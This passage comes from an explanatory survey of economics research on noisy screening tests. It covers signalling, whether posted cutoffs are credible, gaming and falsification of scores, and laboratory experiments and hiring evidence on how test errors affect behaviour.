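When the errors are false fails, no unable worker passes, but firms with worse tests fail to recognise some able workers. There is then essentially one equilibrium. The able workers who are easiest to recognise skip school and earn their full worth of 2. Those who are harder to recognise also skip school but earn a range of lower wages, because some of the firms that hire them accept everyone and so employ unable workers at the same pay. The hardest to recognise go to school. Equally productive workers with the same schooling can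 therefore earn different wages because some are harder to assess.

In this case, higher demand for workers in Kurlat and Scheuer's model reduces the number of people who study but increases how much each of them has to study. More firms hire selectively and fewer accept everyone, so unable workers have less chance of a good wage without schooling. They are then more tempted to study, so able workers need more schooling to set themselves apart.

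A test can even create separation when the signal takes the same effort from everyone. Weksler and Zik (2022), in *Informative tests in signaling environments*, give the example of extracurricular activities, which take up a student's time whatever their academic ability. Without a test, such a signal would be pointless because anyone could copy it. But if the screener also gives a test, able candidates are more confident than less able ones that the result will support the impression the signal creates.

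The signal raises the screener's belief that a candidate is able before the screener sees the test result. Able candidates expect a better reputation after the test than unable candidates do, and the size of this gap depends on the screener's belief before the test. In equilibrium, the signal raises that belief to the level where the gap is largest, and just enough unable candidates imitate the able to keep it there. If the belief is already above that level without a signal, nobody sends one.

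The test in the running example errs equally in both directions, so the difference is greatest at a belief of 50%. All 30 able candidates therefore send the costly signal, and so do 30 of the 70 unable ones. A test that is better at exposing the unable than at confirming the able is more useful when the belief is high, so it supports a higher belief and discourages more unable candidates from sending the signal. Weksler and Zik conclude that separation depends on how informative low grades are compared with high ones.

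A screener can learn more by giving a less informative test. Suppose that half of able candidates get a distinction, 40% of unable ones fail, and everyone else gets an ordinary pass. A distinction or a fail then reveals whether a candidate is able. But the difference in expected reputation between able and unable candidates shrinks as the screener's belief in a candidate's ability rises, so nobody sends the costly signal. The screener remains unsure about everyone who gets an ordinary pass, which is half of the able candidates and 60% of the unable ones.

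Now suppose the screener abolishes distinctions and records them as ordinary passes. The results contain strictly less information, but able candidates can now separate completely by paying for a signal that costs 60% of the value of being thought able. An unable candidate who paid the same would have a 40% chance of failing and being exposed, and so could not expect to gain. The screener learns who is able, but both types of candidate are worse off. If being thought able for certain is worth 1, the expected payoff falls from 0.63 to 0.40 for able candidates and from 0.16 to 0 for unable ones.

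Weksler and Zik suggest that grade inflation could have a similar benefit. When nearly everyone gets an A or a B, a high grade reveals little about a candidate, but a low grade is strong evidence of low ability. The argument requires the cost of the signal to be unrelated to ability. The screener must also commit to the test before candidates decide whether to send the signal, and candidates must believe it will use only that test. If they suspected that it was still looking at the distinctions, they would stop sending the signal.

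## Whether a posted cutoff can be believed

Candidates respond to the cutoff they expect the screener to apply, which may differ from the posted one. They have the most reason to doubt a posted cutoff when it deters every unable candidate.

In the running example, let e be 0.10 and the cost of applying 0.2R. If candidates expect the screener to enforce the pass mark, only the 30 able ones apply, and the screener gains by waiving it for the three who fail. But if candidates expect the screener to accept everyone who applies, the 70 unable ones apply too. Three able and 63 unable candidates then fail, and the screener does better to reject all 66. So candidates cannot correctly expect the screener always to enforce the pass mark or always to waive it.

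### How many unable candidates have to apply

The only equilibrium in which anyone applies lies between these extremes. Enough unable candidates apply to make the screener indifferent between accepting and rejecting people who fail, and the screener accepts just enough of those people to make unable candidates indifferent between applying and staying out.

Three able candidates fail, so three unable ones must fail as well. Unable applicants fail 90% of the time, so about 3.3 of the 70 unable candidates, or 5%, have to apply. An unable applicant needs a 20% chance of acceptance to break even but has only a 10% chance of passing. The other 10 points have to come from being accepted after failing, so the screener must accept 11% of those who fail. In practice, this might happen through successful appeals or managers sometimes overruling the test.

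At other error rates e, the share of unable candidates who apply is (3/7) × e/(1 − e), and the share of failures that the screener accepts is (0.2 − e)/(1 − e).

| Error e | Unable who apply | Failures accepted | Payoff without commitment | Payoff with commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2% | 16% | 0.284 | 0.285 |
| 0.10 | 5% | 11% | 0.267 | 0.270 |
| 0.15 | 8% | 6% | 0.247 | 0.255 |
| Just under 0.20 | 11% | Almost none | 0.225 | 0.240 |

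A less accurate test fails more able candidates, so more unable candidates have to apply before the screener is willing to reject those who fail. Once e exceeds 0.20 and all the unable candidates apply, about nine in ten of those who fail are unable. This makes the cutoff fully credible, but there is no longer any self-selection.

The losses in this table are small, but they grow when the screener relies on the cost of applying to make up for a poor test. At e = 0.45, a cost of R/2 gives a payoff of 0.165 if the screener enforces the pass mark. If the screener can't commit to the pass mark, 35% of unable candidates apply and the payoff falls to 0.055. Raising the cost further doesn't help, because the screener would accept more candidates who fail, until unable candidates broke even again.

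A screener that sees scores, and not just passes and fails, has no need to accept failures at random. For the bell-curve tests with a cost of 0.2R, the outcomes are:

| Noise | Cutoff | Unable who apply without commitment | Value without commitment | Value with commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 54 | 31% | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| 10 points | 58 | 60% | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| 20 points | 67 | 58% | 0.03 | 0.11 |

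The cutoff is the same with and without commitment because in both cases it is the score at which unable candidates break even. Without commitment, the screener will enforce the cutoff only if a candidate who scores exactly at it is equally likely to be able or unable. For that to hold, many unable candidates must apply, and a fifth of them pass. The screener then enforces the posted cutoff exactly, but on the noisiest test it still loses most of what it would have gained from a binding promise.

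A reputation for firmness can replace a binding promise, although it is harder to sustain when the test is accurate, because the screener then has less to lose from being thought lenient. Suppose candidates would never believe the screener again after one waiver. In the running example with e = 0.10, a screener who waives the pass mark gains 0.03 at once and loses about 0.003 in each later round, so the losses take nine rounds to match the gain. On the bell-curve test with 20 points of noise, the screener gains 0.19 and loses 0.08 a round, so the losses outweigh the gain within three rounds.

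### What commitment buys

Commitment is worth more when candidates can raise their scores without becoming more able. In the example from Si and Zhou in which ability runs from 5 to 15 and the standard is 11, greater precision eventually harmed the screener by attracting imitators just below the standard. They prove that this harm disappears if the screener can commit to a cutoff before candidates choose their effort. Solving their equations for the best committed cutoff gives these payoffs:

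| Noise | Payoff without commitment | Payoff with commitment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.77 |
| Almost none | 0.28 | 0.80 |

With almost no noise, the committed cutoff is 11 instead of 7.8. A candidate of ability 11 would have to give up the whole reward to reach it, so nobody below the standard tries. With more noise, the best committed cutoff also discourages some candidates just above the standard. Greater precision then encourages only able candidates to try, so it always helps.

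The screener would abandon such a cutoff if it could, because nearly everyone who just missed it would be capable. A screener would also want to drop Penn and Patty's reversed rules once people had responded to them.

Promising to use a less precise test is a weaker remedy. In the example, a screener without a binding cutoff would do best with a noise level of about 3.2. But once candidates have chosen their effort, a more precise test always improves the screener's decisions. If candidates cannot see which test the screener uses, they will therefore expect the most precise one available, and the screener will get the low payoff from that test. Si and Zhou also show that a screener who can commit to a cutoff gains nothing more by committing to a level of precision.

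A fixed number of places can partly replace a promise to keep to the cutoff. Suppose a university in the example has exactly 40 places for every 100 candidates and has to fill them. It cannot admit someone who narrowly missed the cutoff without turning away someone with a higher score, so it has no reason to make an exception. With almost no noise, it admits exactly the 40 able candidates. Si and Zhou make a similar point about two candidates competing for one position, where choosing the higher score is best both before and after the screener sees the scores. They say only that quotas in general "may" reduce the harm from precision. A quota of the wrong size also does harm, since a university with 60 places would have to admit 20 unable candidates.

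More precise tests also help under commitment outside this model. Ball and Kattwinkel (2019), in *Probabilistic Verification in Mechanism Design*, study a seller that checks customers' claims with imperfect pass/fail tests and can commit fully to how it will use the results. As the tests become more precise, the arrangement that earns the seller the most allocates goods more efficiently.

### When the firm decides how hard to test

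A firm that keeps to its pass mark may still skip the test when a candidate makes a good first impression. Suppose a test with e = 0.10 costs 0.05, on the scale where hiring an able candidate is worth 1. The test is worth giving only if the firm thinks the candidate's chance of being able is between 15% and 85%. The firm rejects candidates below that range and hires those above it, without testing either group.

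Suppose candidates can improve the firm's opinion of them with a costly signal, such as a course. If the signal raises the firm's estimate of the chance that a candidate is able from 10% to 30%, the firm starts testing. An able candidate's chance of a job rises from zero to 90% and an unable candidate's from zero to 10%, so able candidates will pay more for the signal. If the signal raises the estimate from 60% to 90%, the firm stops testing. An able candidate's chance of a job rises only from 90% to 100%, while an unable candidate's rises from 10% to 100%. Unable candidates would pay nine times as much, so the signal cannot distinguish able candidates from unable ones.

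Figueroa and Guadalupi's *Testing the sender* (2020) finds this pattern under several models of how a firm acquires information. The journal version (2021) defines the firm's effectiveness as its chance of hiring a suitable worker minus its chance of hiring an unsuitable one. This pass-rate gap depends on the firm's own decisions, and it rises and then falls as the firm's opinion of the worker improves. While the gap is rising, suitable workers send a costly signal and at least some unsuitable workers do not. Once it is falling, unsuitable workers would copy any signal, so both groups send the same one and the firm learns only from its test.

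A promise to test everyone equally hard would remove unable candidates' extra reason to impress. But if the firm already puts a candidate's chance of being able at 90%, even a fail would only lower it to 50%. Since the test costs money and could hardly improve the firm's decision, the firm would be tempted to skip it.

### Giving a gameable score less weight

Posting a rule tells candidates what to game, meaning how to raise their scores without becoming more able. If everyone gamed to the same extent, the screener could simply subtract it. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, consider people who differ in how well they game. Their screener gives a graded response, such as an interest rate based on a credit score. The score is

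x = η + mβγ,

where η is the score a person would get without gaming, which is what the screener wants to know, and γ is that person's gaming ability. The weight β is how much the screener's response rises with each point of score, and m measures how easily people in general can game. A larger β makes gaming more rewarding, so differences in γ obscure more of the differences in η.

In Frankel and Kartik's illustration, a screener studies scores that have never affected anyone's treatment and finds that they justify a weight of 1. When it applies that weight, people start gaming the scores, which makes them less informative and justifies a lower weight. If the screener keeps updating its rule, it might settle at 0.7, where new data justify the weight already in use. It would do better to commit to a weight of about 0.6. People would then game less, and the new data would justify a weight of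 about 0.75, so keeping to 0.6 means leaving some of the information unused.

Suppose that η and γ are unrelated and that gaming is just easy enough for the weight to settle at 0.7. As a fraction of the error from ignoring scores altogether, the screener's average squared error is then 0.87 at a weight of 1, 0.30 at 0.7 and 0.27 at 0.6. Most of the improvement comes from taking gaming into account, which requires no commitment. Committing to 0.6 reduces the remaining error by about a tenth.

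Under the model's assumptions, some reduction in the weight below the settling point always helps, at least slightly. At 0.7 the screener makes the best use of its data, so a slight reduction does almost no harm, while the drop in gaming brings an immediate gain. Frankel and Kartik note that competition makes the promise hard to keep. A single bank that underused credit scores would be at a disadvantage to its rivals, while the benefit of less gaming would depend on the whole market. They suggest that this might justify government intervention.

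### Tests with deliberate errors

A screener who must either accept or reject candidates can reduce the reward for gaming a test by building errors into it. Skreta and Perez-Richet (2021), in *Test Design under Falsification*, study candidates who can falsify what a test measures, as carmakers did when they fitted devices that altered emissions during tests.

Suppose all 100 candidates in the running example take a free test, and an unable candidate can pay 0.2R to falsify the result and look exactly like an able one. If the test is perfect and the screener accepts everyone who passes, all 70 unable candidates falsify. Only 30% of those who pass are able, so the screener should reject them. But if the screener rejects everyone, nobody pays to falsify, so every pass is genuine and the screener should accept those who pass. Skreta and Perez-Richet show that with a perfect test, no consistent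 set of expectations exists in this case.

In their model, the screener's best test fails everyone who looks unable and passes only 20% of those who look able. Falsifying costs 0.2R and brings an expected reward of 0.2R, so unable candidates gain nothing by doing it. The screener accepts six able candidates and no unable ones, for a payoff of 0.06. In general, the chance that an able candidate passes equals the cost of falsifying divided by the reward, until that cost reaches the full reward and a perfect test becomes possible.

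The screener does not want to overturn these results, even though the test wrongly fails 24 able candidates. The 70 unable candidates also fail, so only about a quarter of those who fail are able. In the application example, the unable had stayed away, so every fail was a mistake. Skreta and Perez-Richet prove that once the test is fixed, the screener gains nothing from also committing to its decisions. But the test must stay fixed, and the screener must not see the evidence behind a fail, because that evidence would reveal who was able.

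Falsification can sometimes improve selection if ability has more than two levels. In one of their examples, candidates are worth −3, 1 or 3 to the screener, and they must give up a fifth of the reward, R, for each unit by which they exaggerate their worth. The test passes only those who appear to be worth 3. Candidates worth 1 give up 0.4R to appear so, but those worth −3 do not try, because they would have to give up 1.2R, which is more than the reward. The screener therefore accepts everyone worth 1 or 3 and rejects everyone worth −3. If it openly lowered the standard to 1, candidates worth −3 would meet it by falsifying, because they would give up only 0.8R.

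The screener can do much better if it can observe how much candidates as a group falsify, for example from the distribution of results. It then trusts good results less when there is more falsification, which discourages candidates from falsifying even when it costs them nothing. With two levels of ability, the best test in this case gives the screener at least half the payoff it would get from seeing ability directly. In the running example that is 0.15. If falsification were free and the screener could not observe it, no test would have any value.

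### The burden on able candidates

In the three-level example, candidates worth 1 incur a cost of 0.4R to prove something false when the truth should have been enough. The same happens whenever a screener raises its cutoff to allow for gaming. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) gives an example in which scores run from 1 to 100, people with a true score of at least 50 qualify, and each extra point costs a third of the reward. People game only if the cost is less than the gain, so a posted cutoff of 50 lets in people whose true scores are 48 and 49. A cutoff of 52 sorts everyone correctly, but people at 50 and 51 now have to game to get what they deserve, at a cost of two-thirds and one-third of the reward, respectively.

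*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2019) defines the *social burden* as the average cost that qualified people must incur to be accepted. It assumes that looking more likely to be qualified is costly and looking less likely is not. Milli and colleagues then prove that a screener who starts from the cutoff that would be best without gaming can become more accurate only by raising it, and that any such gain in accuracy increases the social burden. The most accurate cutoff is therefore the most burdensome one worth considering. They argue that most institutions should choose a cutoff between that one and the one that would be best without gaming.

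The burden can also fall unevenly. If each point cost some people two-thirds of the reward instead of one-third, a qualified person in that group with a true score of 50 would have to spend more than the reward is worth to reach 52, and so would be rejected. Milli and colleagues find that making the rule more accurate widens the gap in burden between advantaged and disadvantaged groups.

A lottery near the cutoff can spare qualified people the cost of gaming the test. In Braverman and Garg's example, suppose there is one person at each score. The screener could accept a score of 49 with probability one-third, a score of 50 with probability two-thirds and every higher score always. Nobody would game the test, because no extra point would raise the chance of acceptance enough to justify its cost. The screener would make two-thirds of a mistake on average. A cutoff of 52 would lead to no mistakes,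 but qualified people would together spend the equivalent of one reward on gaming. The lottery is therefore better if a mistake matters as much as one reward.

But the lottery works only if the screener can commit to it. Because nobody games the test under the lottery, the screener knows that the person at 50 qualifies and the person at 49 does not, so it would rather apply a sharp cutoff of 50. Braverman and Garg prove that a screener is similarly tempted to abandon any random rule that is more accurate than every fixed cutoff. They add that the law may require equal treatment of people with equal scores, and that when there are many screeners, as in college admissions, each has little reason to keep up a lottery that benefits the whole market.

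Adding noise to the scores is easier to sustain than a promised lottery, because the screener never sees the information it would be tempted to use. For example, a regulator could restrict what colleges learn about applicants. Braverman and Garg construct cases in which such noise makes a fixed cutoff more accurate. Noise can also make the cutoff fairer to a minority that finds gaming harder or easier than the majority does. Without noise, a cutoff chosen to suit the majority rejects qualified members of a minority that finds gaming harder and accepts unqualified members of one that finds it easier. With noisy scores, the screener doesn't need to promise a lottery, but these results still assume that it keeps to the cutoff it posts.

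Another proposal is to let a classifier decline to decide borderline cases and send them, for example, to a human reviewer. Alkarmi, Huang and Liu (2025), in *When In Doubt, Abstain*, prove that this option, used optimally, never makes the classifier's owner worse off, since the owner can always decline to use it. They also find that it can deter gaming when gaming is hard but not prohibitively so.

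In their main example, true scores are spread evenly from −2 to 2, and people above zero qualify. The effort of gaming rises with the square of the distance moved, and we can scale it so that nobody will move more than one point. With a cutoff of zero and no abstention, unqualified people between −1 and 0 game their way in, so the classifier misjudges a quarter of all candidates. If it instead abstains on every score between −1 and 1, reaching an accepted score is no longer worth the effort for unqualified people, but it still is for qualified people between 0 and 1. The classifier then makes no mistakes, and only the quarter of candidates between −1 and 0 need review. If each review counts as 0.3 of a mistake, the owner's loss per candidate falls from 0.25 to 0.075.

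Qualified people bear much of the burden. Those between 0 and 1, half of all who qualify, lose the equivalent of a third of the reward on average to escape the zone of abstention. The rule affects them just as a raised cutoff would. A plain cutoff of 1 would sort everyone equally well and save the cost of the reviews, but Alkarmi and colleagues hold the classifier fixed and optimise only the choice of when it abstains. Their case for abstention is therefore strongest where the owner cannot move the cutoff.

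### When the cutoff reveals how hard the task is

Candidates may also learn about the task ahead from a posted cutoff. Izgarshev and Lukyanov (2025), in *Advising with Threshold Tests*, model an advisor who knows how difficult a project is and commits to a cutoff for an ability test. The candidate knows neither the difficulty nor their own ability. After learning whether they passed, they choose how hard to work, and they succeed if their ability multiplied by their effort is at least the difficulty. The advisor wants what is best for the candidate.

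Suppose ability is spread evenly from 0 to 1, success adds 1 to a candidate's payoff, an effort of e subtracts e², and the advisor always sets the cutoff at twice the difficulty. Candidates who see a cutoff of 0.4 can then infer that the difficulty is 0.2. Anyone who passes has an ability of at least 0.4 and is sure to succeed with an effort of 0.5, which subtracts 0.25. Anyone who fails does best to give up. If the cutoff is 0.6, candidates can infer that the difficulty is 0.3, and those who pass are again sure to succeed with an effort of 0.5. If the advisor posted the same cutoff for both projects, candidates would have to guess how much effort was enough.

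Here separation and pooling describe the advisor's cutoffs, not the candidates' actions. Cutoffs are separating if each level of difficulty has its own, and pooling if all levels share one. Izgarshev and Lukyanov show that the best cutoff never falls as difficulty rises, and that a separating equilibrium exists if almost every level of difficulty has only one best cutoff. If the same cutoff is best over a range of difficulties, the advisor can pool within that range and separate outside it.

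Any single cutoff can also be an equilibrium if candidates would react badly enough to a different one, for instance by concluding that the project was hopeless. A standard refinement rules out such an equilibrium when a slightly different cutoff would benefit the advisor at exactly one level of difficulty. Candidates who saw that cutoff should infer that the project has that difficulty, and the advisor would then gain by posting it.

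Separation's advantage grows with the value of success and shrinks when the cost of effort rises more steeply. According to the formulas in Izgarshev and Lukyanov's main example, the advantage is also greater when projects are usually hard, although they call this the case of low complexity in their commentary. When projects are usually easy, a moderate effort nearly always succeeds, so candidates gain little from knowing the exact difficulty.

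Test errors weaken the case for separating cutoffs. They make a pass weaker evidence of ability, so knowing the task's difficulty is less useful for choosing how hard to work. Izgarshev and Lukyanov find that the range of conditions in which separation is clearly better shrinks steadily as error rates rise. They advise institutions with noisy tests, such as new exam formats or shallow audits, to be more cautious about moving their cutoffs in response to apparent changes in the task's difficulty.

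## Laboratory experiments

The effects of a test's errors on behaviour are hard to measure outside a laboratory, because researchers usually know no more than the screener about who was able. Rizzolli and Stanca point out, for example, that a rise in convictions may reflect more crime, more convictions of innocent people or fewer acquittals of guilty ones. An experimenter can avoid this problem by assigning ability, setting the error rate and telling all participants what it is. However, ability in such an experiment is only an assigned set of payoffs, and the stakes are small.

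### Signalling through noise

De Haan and colleagues ran a laboratory game close to Spence's. Effort produces nothing, everyone would rather make none, and the screener sees only a noisy measure of it. When the screener starts out pessimistic, pooling is an equilibrium at every level of noise. Separation is an equilibrium at intermediate and high noise but not at low noise.

As their theory predicts, able participants who aimed to separate made more effort as noise rose, because a noisier score requires a larger safety margin. The theory doesn't predict whether people will separate or pool when both are equilibria. In the experiment, groups tended to shift from separating to pooling as noise rose, perhaps because the larger margin meant that separating took more effort.

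At low noise, participants separated and kept separating, even though no separating equilibrium exists there. De Haan and colleagues explain this with a learning model in which people respond to what they have seen others do, copy others and repeat what has worked for them before. In the running example, separation unravels because the screener realises that a score just below the cutoff probably belongs to an unlucky able candidate. Such scores are rare when noise is low, so people who learn this way get few chances to discover this.

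The result is a reason to doubt Si and Zhou's prediction that a very precise test would quickly attract imitators. It is less relevant to Bilancini and Boncinelli's argument for pooling, which is about graded responses such as wages.

### When able people prefer more effort

Jeitschko and Normann studied a game in which noise should encourage separation. At the University of Bonn, 160 participants played 40 rounds as workers and personnel managers, switching roles every five rounds and meeting a randomly chosen partner each time. An able worker's preferred effort was 50 and an unable worker's was 40. Workers lost d²/2 points for choosing an effort d units from their preferred one and earned 100 points if hired. Managers earned 100 points for hiring an able worker or rejecting an unable one. Some managers saw the worker's exact effort, while others saw it with normally distributed noise with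 a standard deviation of 5. The share of able workers was one-third in half the sessions and two-thirds in the rest.

Suppose two-thirds of workers are able and managers see effort exactly. If both kinds of worker choose 50, managers hire everyone, since most workers are able. An unable worker would gain 50 points from the lower effort by choosing 40, but a manager might take that choice as proof of inability, and the worker would lose 100 points by not being hired. Pooling at 50 is therefore an equilibrium. There are others, but both kinds of worker prefer this one, and Jeitschko and Normann use it as their prediction.

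Noise makes this pooling impossible. If everyone chose 50, bad luck would sometimes produce a score of 40, and a manager who expected everyone to choose 50 would hire a worker with that score anyway. An unable worker could then safely drop to 40. But once the two kinds of worker choose different efforts, scores help the manager tell them apart, and both kinds gain by aiming above their preferred effort. The first extra unit of effort loses a worker only half a point and raises the chance of being hired. In the only equilibrium, unable workers choose 48 and able workers choose 54. This argument does not apply to de Haan and colleagues' game, because everyone there prefers to make no effort.

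The following results come from the last 20 rounds. The effort difference is the able workers' average effort minus the unable workers'. T is the share of able workers whom managers hired, and F is the share of unable workers whom they hired.

| Share able | Noise | Effort difference, predicted | Effort difference, observed | T and F, predicted | T and F, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-third | None | 14.1 | 7.2 | 100%, 0% | 61%, 23% |
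| One-third | 5 | 12.5 | 7.6 | 83%, 6% | 61%, 27% |
| Two-thirds | None | 0 | 4.0 | 100%, 100% | 86%, 47% |
| Two-thirds | 5 | 6.0 | 5.8 | 88%, 49% | 83%, 57% |

When two-thirds of the workers were able, noise increased the effort difference from 4.0 to 5.8. Without noise, workers pooled only partially, with about half of the unable workers' choices and 65% of the able workers' choices at exactly 50. Because participants interacted within groups of ten, each condition provides only four independent observations. If noise made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the theory about 6% of the time (p = 0.057). The evidence for the overall pattern is stronger, because the effort differences in the four conditions fall in almost the predicted order, which would be much less likely by chance (p = 0.006).

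Participants also seem to have understood that noise could hide that a worker was unable. Without noise, an effort of 45 should expose an unable worker just as surely as 40 does, but with noise it can produce a score that an unlucky able worker might also get. Unable workers chose efforts strictly between 40 and 50 only 6% of the time without noise, but 39% of the time with it.

The hiring decisions fit the theory less well. When two-thirds of the workers were able, the theory predicted that noise would raise the gap in pass rates between able and less able workers from zero to 39 percentage points. The gap was 39 points without noise and about a third smaller with it. Noise slightly widened the gap in effort between the two groups, as predicted, but did not help managers tell them apart.

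Managers gained little from the scores in any condition. A manager who ignored them could be right 67% of the time by hiring everyone when two-thirds of workers were able and nobody when one-third were. The hiring rates in the table imply that managers who used the scores were right between 69% and 75% of the time. The gain fell furthest short of what was possible when one-third of workers were able. In that case, the scores should have added 33 correct decisions per 100 without noise but added only about five, and with noise they should have added 24 but added only about two.

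Workers and managers both contributed to this. When one-third of workers were able and scores were noisy, for example, unable workers chose an average effort of 45.2 instead of 42.5, and able workers chose 52.8 instead of 55. The typical manager's cutoff, the score at which managers hired half the time, was within about three points of the best cutoff in every condition. But individual decisions varied widely around it, so the chance of being hired rose gradually with the score instead of jumping.

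These mistakes cost workers little. Given how managers behaved, the average effort in each condition had an expected payoff at most 5.6% below that of the best effort. A worker could earn at most 200 points in a round, and 500 points were worth one euro, so the loss never exceeded about two cents a round. Jeitschko and Normann suggest that such small losses explain why play did not reach equilibrium faster. Real job applicants have more reason to work out the best response, but they get fewer than 40 attempts.

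Unable workers exaggerated more than able ones in every group, even when two-thirds of workers were unable. This contradicts the theory's prediction that, when the test is noisy, the rarer kind of worker exaggerates more. But the gap was smaller when able workers were rarer, which is the direction the theory predicts.

The equilibrium with noise still described behaviour better overall than the one without, coming closer to the observed averages in 12 of 14 comparisons. Jeitschko and Normann attribute this to hiring mistakes. In the equilibrium with noise, mistakes happen only because scores are unreliable, but people in the experiment also made them through poor judgement. The model may therefore predict well partly because of mistakes it does not account for.

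### Punishing the innocent and acquitting the guilty

Other experiments have tested Png's result that false fails and false passes weaken the incentive to comply by the same amount. Rizzolli and Stanca gave 192 students in Milan the chance to steal €10 from an anonymous partner. Thieves kept the money but paid a €10 fine if the computer convicted them. Without errors, the fine cancels out the gain from stealing. If half of thieves escape the fine, or half of honest people have to pay it, the gap between honest people's and thieves' pass rates falls from 1 to 0.5, and stealing earns €5 more than honesty on average.

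In the first of two studies, 48 students each made ten decisions. Without errors, 29% stole. This share rose to 81% when thieves had a 50% chance of escaping, 87% when honest people had a 50% chance of being fined, and 77% when each error had a 25% chance of occurring. In all three cases with errors, thieves were 50 percentage points more likely to be fined than honest people.

The design explains much of the size of this jump. Without errors, a student who cared only about money would have been exactly indifferent between stealing and not stealing, so even a small error rate would have been enough to change the decision. Where compliance is clearly more profitable, the same errors might change few decisions. The experiment is better evidence about which error does more damage than about the size of the effect.

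The second study addressed that question with 144 new students, who made one decision each:

| Error | Starting money | Outcome if honest | Outcome if a thief | Share who stole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of thieves escape | €10 | €10 | €10 or €20 | 75% |
| Half of honest people pay | €10 | €0 or €10 | €10 | 92% |
| Half of thieves escape | €0 | €0 | €0 or €10 | 94% |
| Half of honest people pay | €20 | €10 or €20 | €20 | 78% |

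Among students who started with €10, punishing the innocent led to more theft than acquitting the guilty (92% versus 75%, p = 0.03). One possible explanation is that people particularly resent being punished for doing the right thing. Another is that they dislike risk. If an extra euro matters more to someone who has less, the chance of ending up with nothing weighs more heavily than an equal chance of ending up with €20 instead of €10.

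Rizzolli and Stanca separated these explanations by changing the starting money (last two rows of the table). With either type of error, about three-quarters of students stole when the possible outcomes were €10 and €20, and more than nine in ten did when they were €0 and €10. The differences between error types were not significant. Rizzolli and Stanca conclude that the way people value money explains the whole asymmetry, with no special aversion to wrongful punishment.

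That conclusion is puzzling because an extra €10 hardly changes anyone's total wealth. Dislike of risk should barely matter at these stakes unless students treated the experiment's money as separate from the rest of their wealth. People facing a large fine or the loss of a job might react differently. Rizzolli and Stanca also note that nobody in their experiment learned who had paid a fine, which removed the public shame that can accompany a real conviction.

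### Mistaken fines for free riders

Markussen and colleagues compared the same two errors in a different setting, with 390 first-year economics students in Copenhagen. Students in groups of five received 20 points each and decided how many to contribute to a common project. Each point contributed gave every member 0.3 points, so contributing helped the group but the contributor lost 0.7 points. The computer then fined students either 0.6 or 0.8 points for each point they kept. Only the higher fine made contributing worthwhile for a selfish student.

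Without fines, students contributed 24% of their points on average. The higher fine raised this to 86%, and the lower one roughly doubled contributions even though students still earned more by keeping their points. The experimenters then introduced an error rate of 25% or 50%. In one version, an error could make a student pay the maximum fine regardless of their contribution, and in the other, it could let a student avoid the fine.

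At these error rates, even the higher fine no longer made contributing worthwhile. With a 25% error rate, for example, contributing a point reduced the expected fine by 0.6 but cost 0.7. Selfish students should therefore have stopped contributing, but contributions fell by only 23% to 42%. They also fell under the lower fine, where errors should have made no difference to selfish students, and they fell further at the higher error rate. Compliance declined gradually as the pass-rate gap narrowed, rather than collapsing at a threshold. Markussen and colleagues suggest that concern for fairness, or a willingness to cooperate with others who do, could explain this.

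Mistakenly fining contributors and failing to fine free riders had almost the same effect, as Png's result implies, except when both the fine and the error rate were at their higher levels. Students then contributed 1.7 points less if contributors risked a mistaken fine than if free riders might escape one. The expected loss from a mistaken fine was greatest in this case, so this difference is consistent with the dislike of risk in the theft experiment.

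A difference in design may also help explain why the two experiments' results differ. Each Copenhagen student made one decision under each error, without learning the result of the first before making the second, and may have tried to be consistent. In Milan, the difference in theft between the two errors was five percentage points when the same students faced both, but 17 points when different students faced each.

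Students did regard the two errors differently. When Markussen and colleagues asked how fair others would think each error was, 58% chose "unfair" or "very unfair" for fining a full contributor, compared with 45% for letting a complete free rider escape. Students were also willing to pay to replace mistaken fines with mistaken escapes, but no more than the change was worth to them in points. Doubling the error rate should have doubled the amount they would pay, but it rose by only about 14%. These students knew the error rates and still underreacted to the difference between them, which is a reason for caution about theories that assume candidates calculate their chances exactly.

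In almost every condition, students earned less with error-prone fines than in the first round without fines, because the fines took away more points than the increased contributions added. This comparison somewhat favors having no fines, since contributions without them started at about 40% and then declined. It still shows that a sufficiently inaccurate test can leave a group worse off than no test, even when it makes people more cooperative.

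### When people enforce the result

A computer imposed the fines in Milan and Copenhagen, so participants had no reason to doubt that the announced rule would apply. Dickson, Gordon and Huber (2009) instead let a participant decide whom to punish, using information that was sometimes wrong. According to Markussen and colleagues, contributions in that experiment were at first similar whether the errors made contributors look like free riders or the reverse. After some rounds, contributions fell faster when contributors could be mistaken for free riders, because the participant in charge punished less often. When mistakes actually occurred, the two kinds had equal effects on later contributions.

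False fails can therefore also weaken compliance by making the screener reluctant to act on a fail. The screener in the running example is tempted to waive the pass mark for a similar reason, although the reluctant participants may have cared more about fairness than about their own payoff.

In another part of the experiment, the person in charge could pay for accurate information or accept free information that sometimes wrongly identified contributors as non-contributors. These errors reduced contributions more when the person in charge had chosen the inaccurate information than when the experimenters had imposed it. More frequent punishment made up for the difference.

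But people who judge uncertain evidence are not always lenient. Sonnemans and van Dijk (2011) asked participants to reach verdicts as judges do. According to Markussen and colleagues' summary, participants often reached the wrong verdict and tended to convict without sufficient grounds, which Sonnemans and van Dijk attribute to systematic errors of reasoning rather than a preference for punishing the innocent.

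## Evidence from hiring and credentials

Employers seldom learn how well the people they rejected would have done. Researchers can still follow the people employers hired, and often judge them by *tenure*, how long they stay. Tenure is a reasonable measure of quality in jobs with high turnover, because an employer that spends weeks training someone loses that investment if the person soon leaves.

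### Employers that adopted a test

Autor and Scarborough (2008), in *Does Job Testing Harm Minority Workers?*, studied a national retailer whose 1,363 stores switched from informal screening to a scored test over about a year. They compared the change in tenure at stores that had switched with the change at stores that had not yet switched, and found that testing raised tenure by 10% or more.

Autor and Scarborough found that the switch had no measurable effect on minority hiring, even though minority applicants scored lower on average. Tenure rose by similar amounts among minority workers and others. They explain this by comparing the test with the screening it replaced. A test reduces a group's hiring if it gives managers a worse impression of the group than they already had, as this test would have done if managers had previously overrated minority applicants. If the old screening and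 the test both rated each group correctly on average, the test would mainly help managers tell individuals apart within each group.

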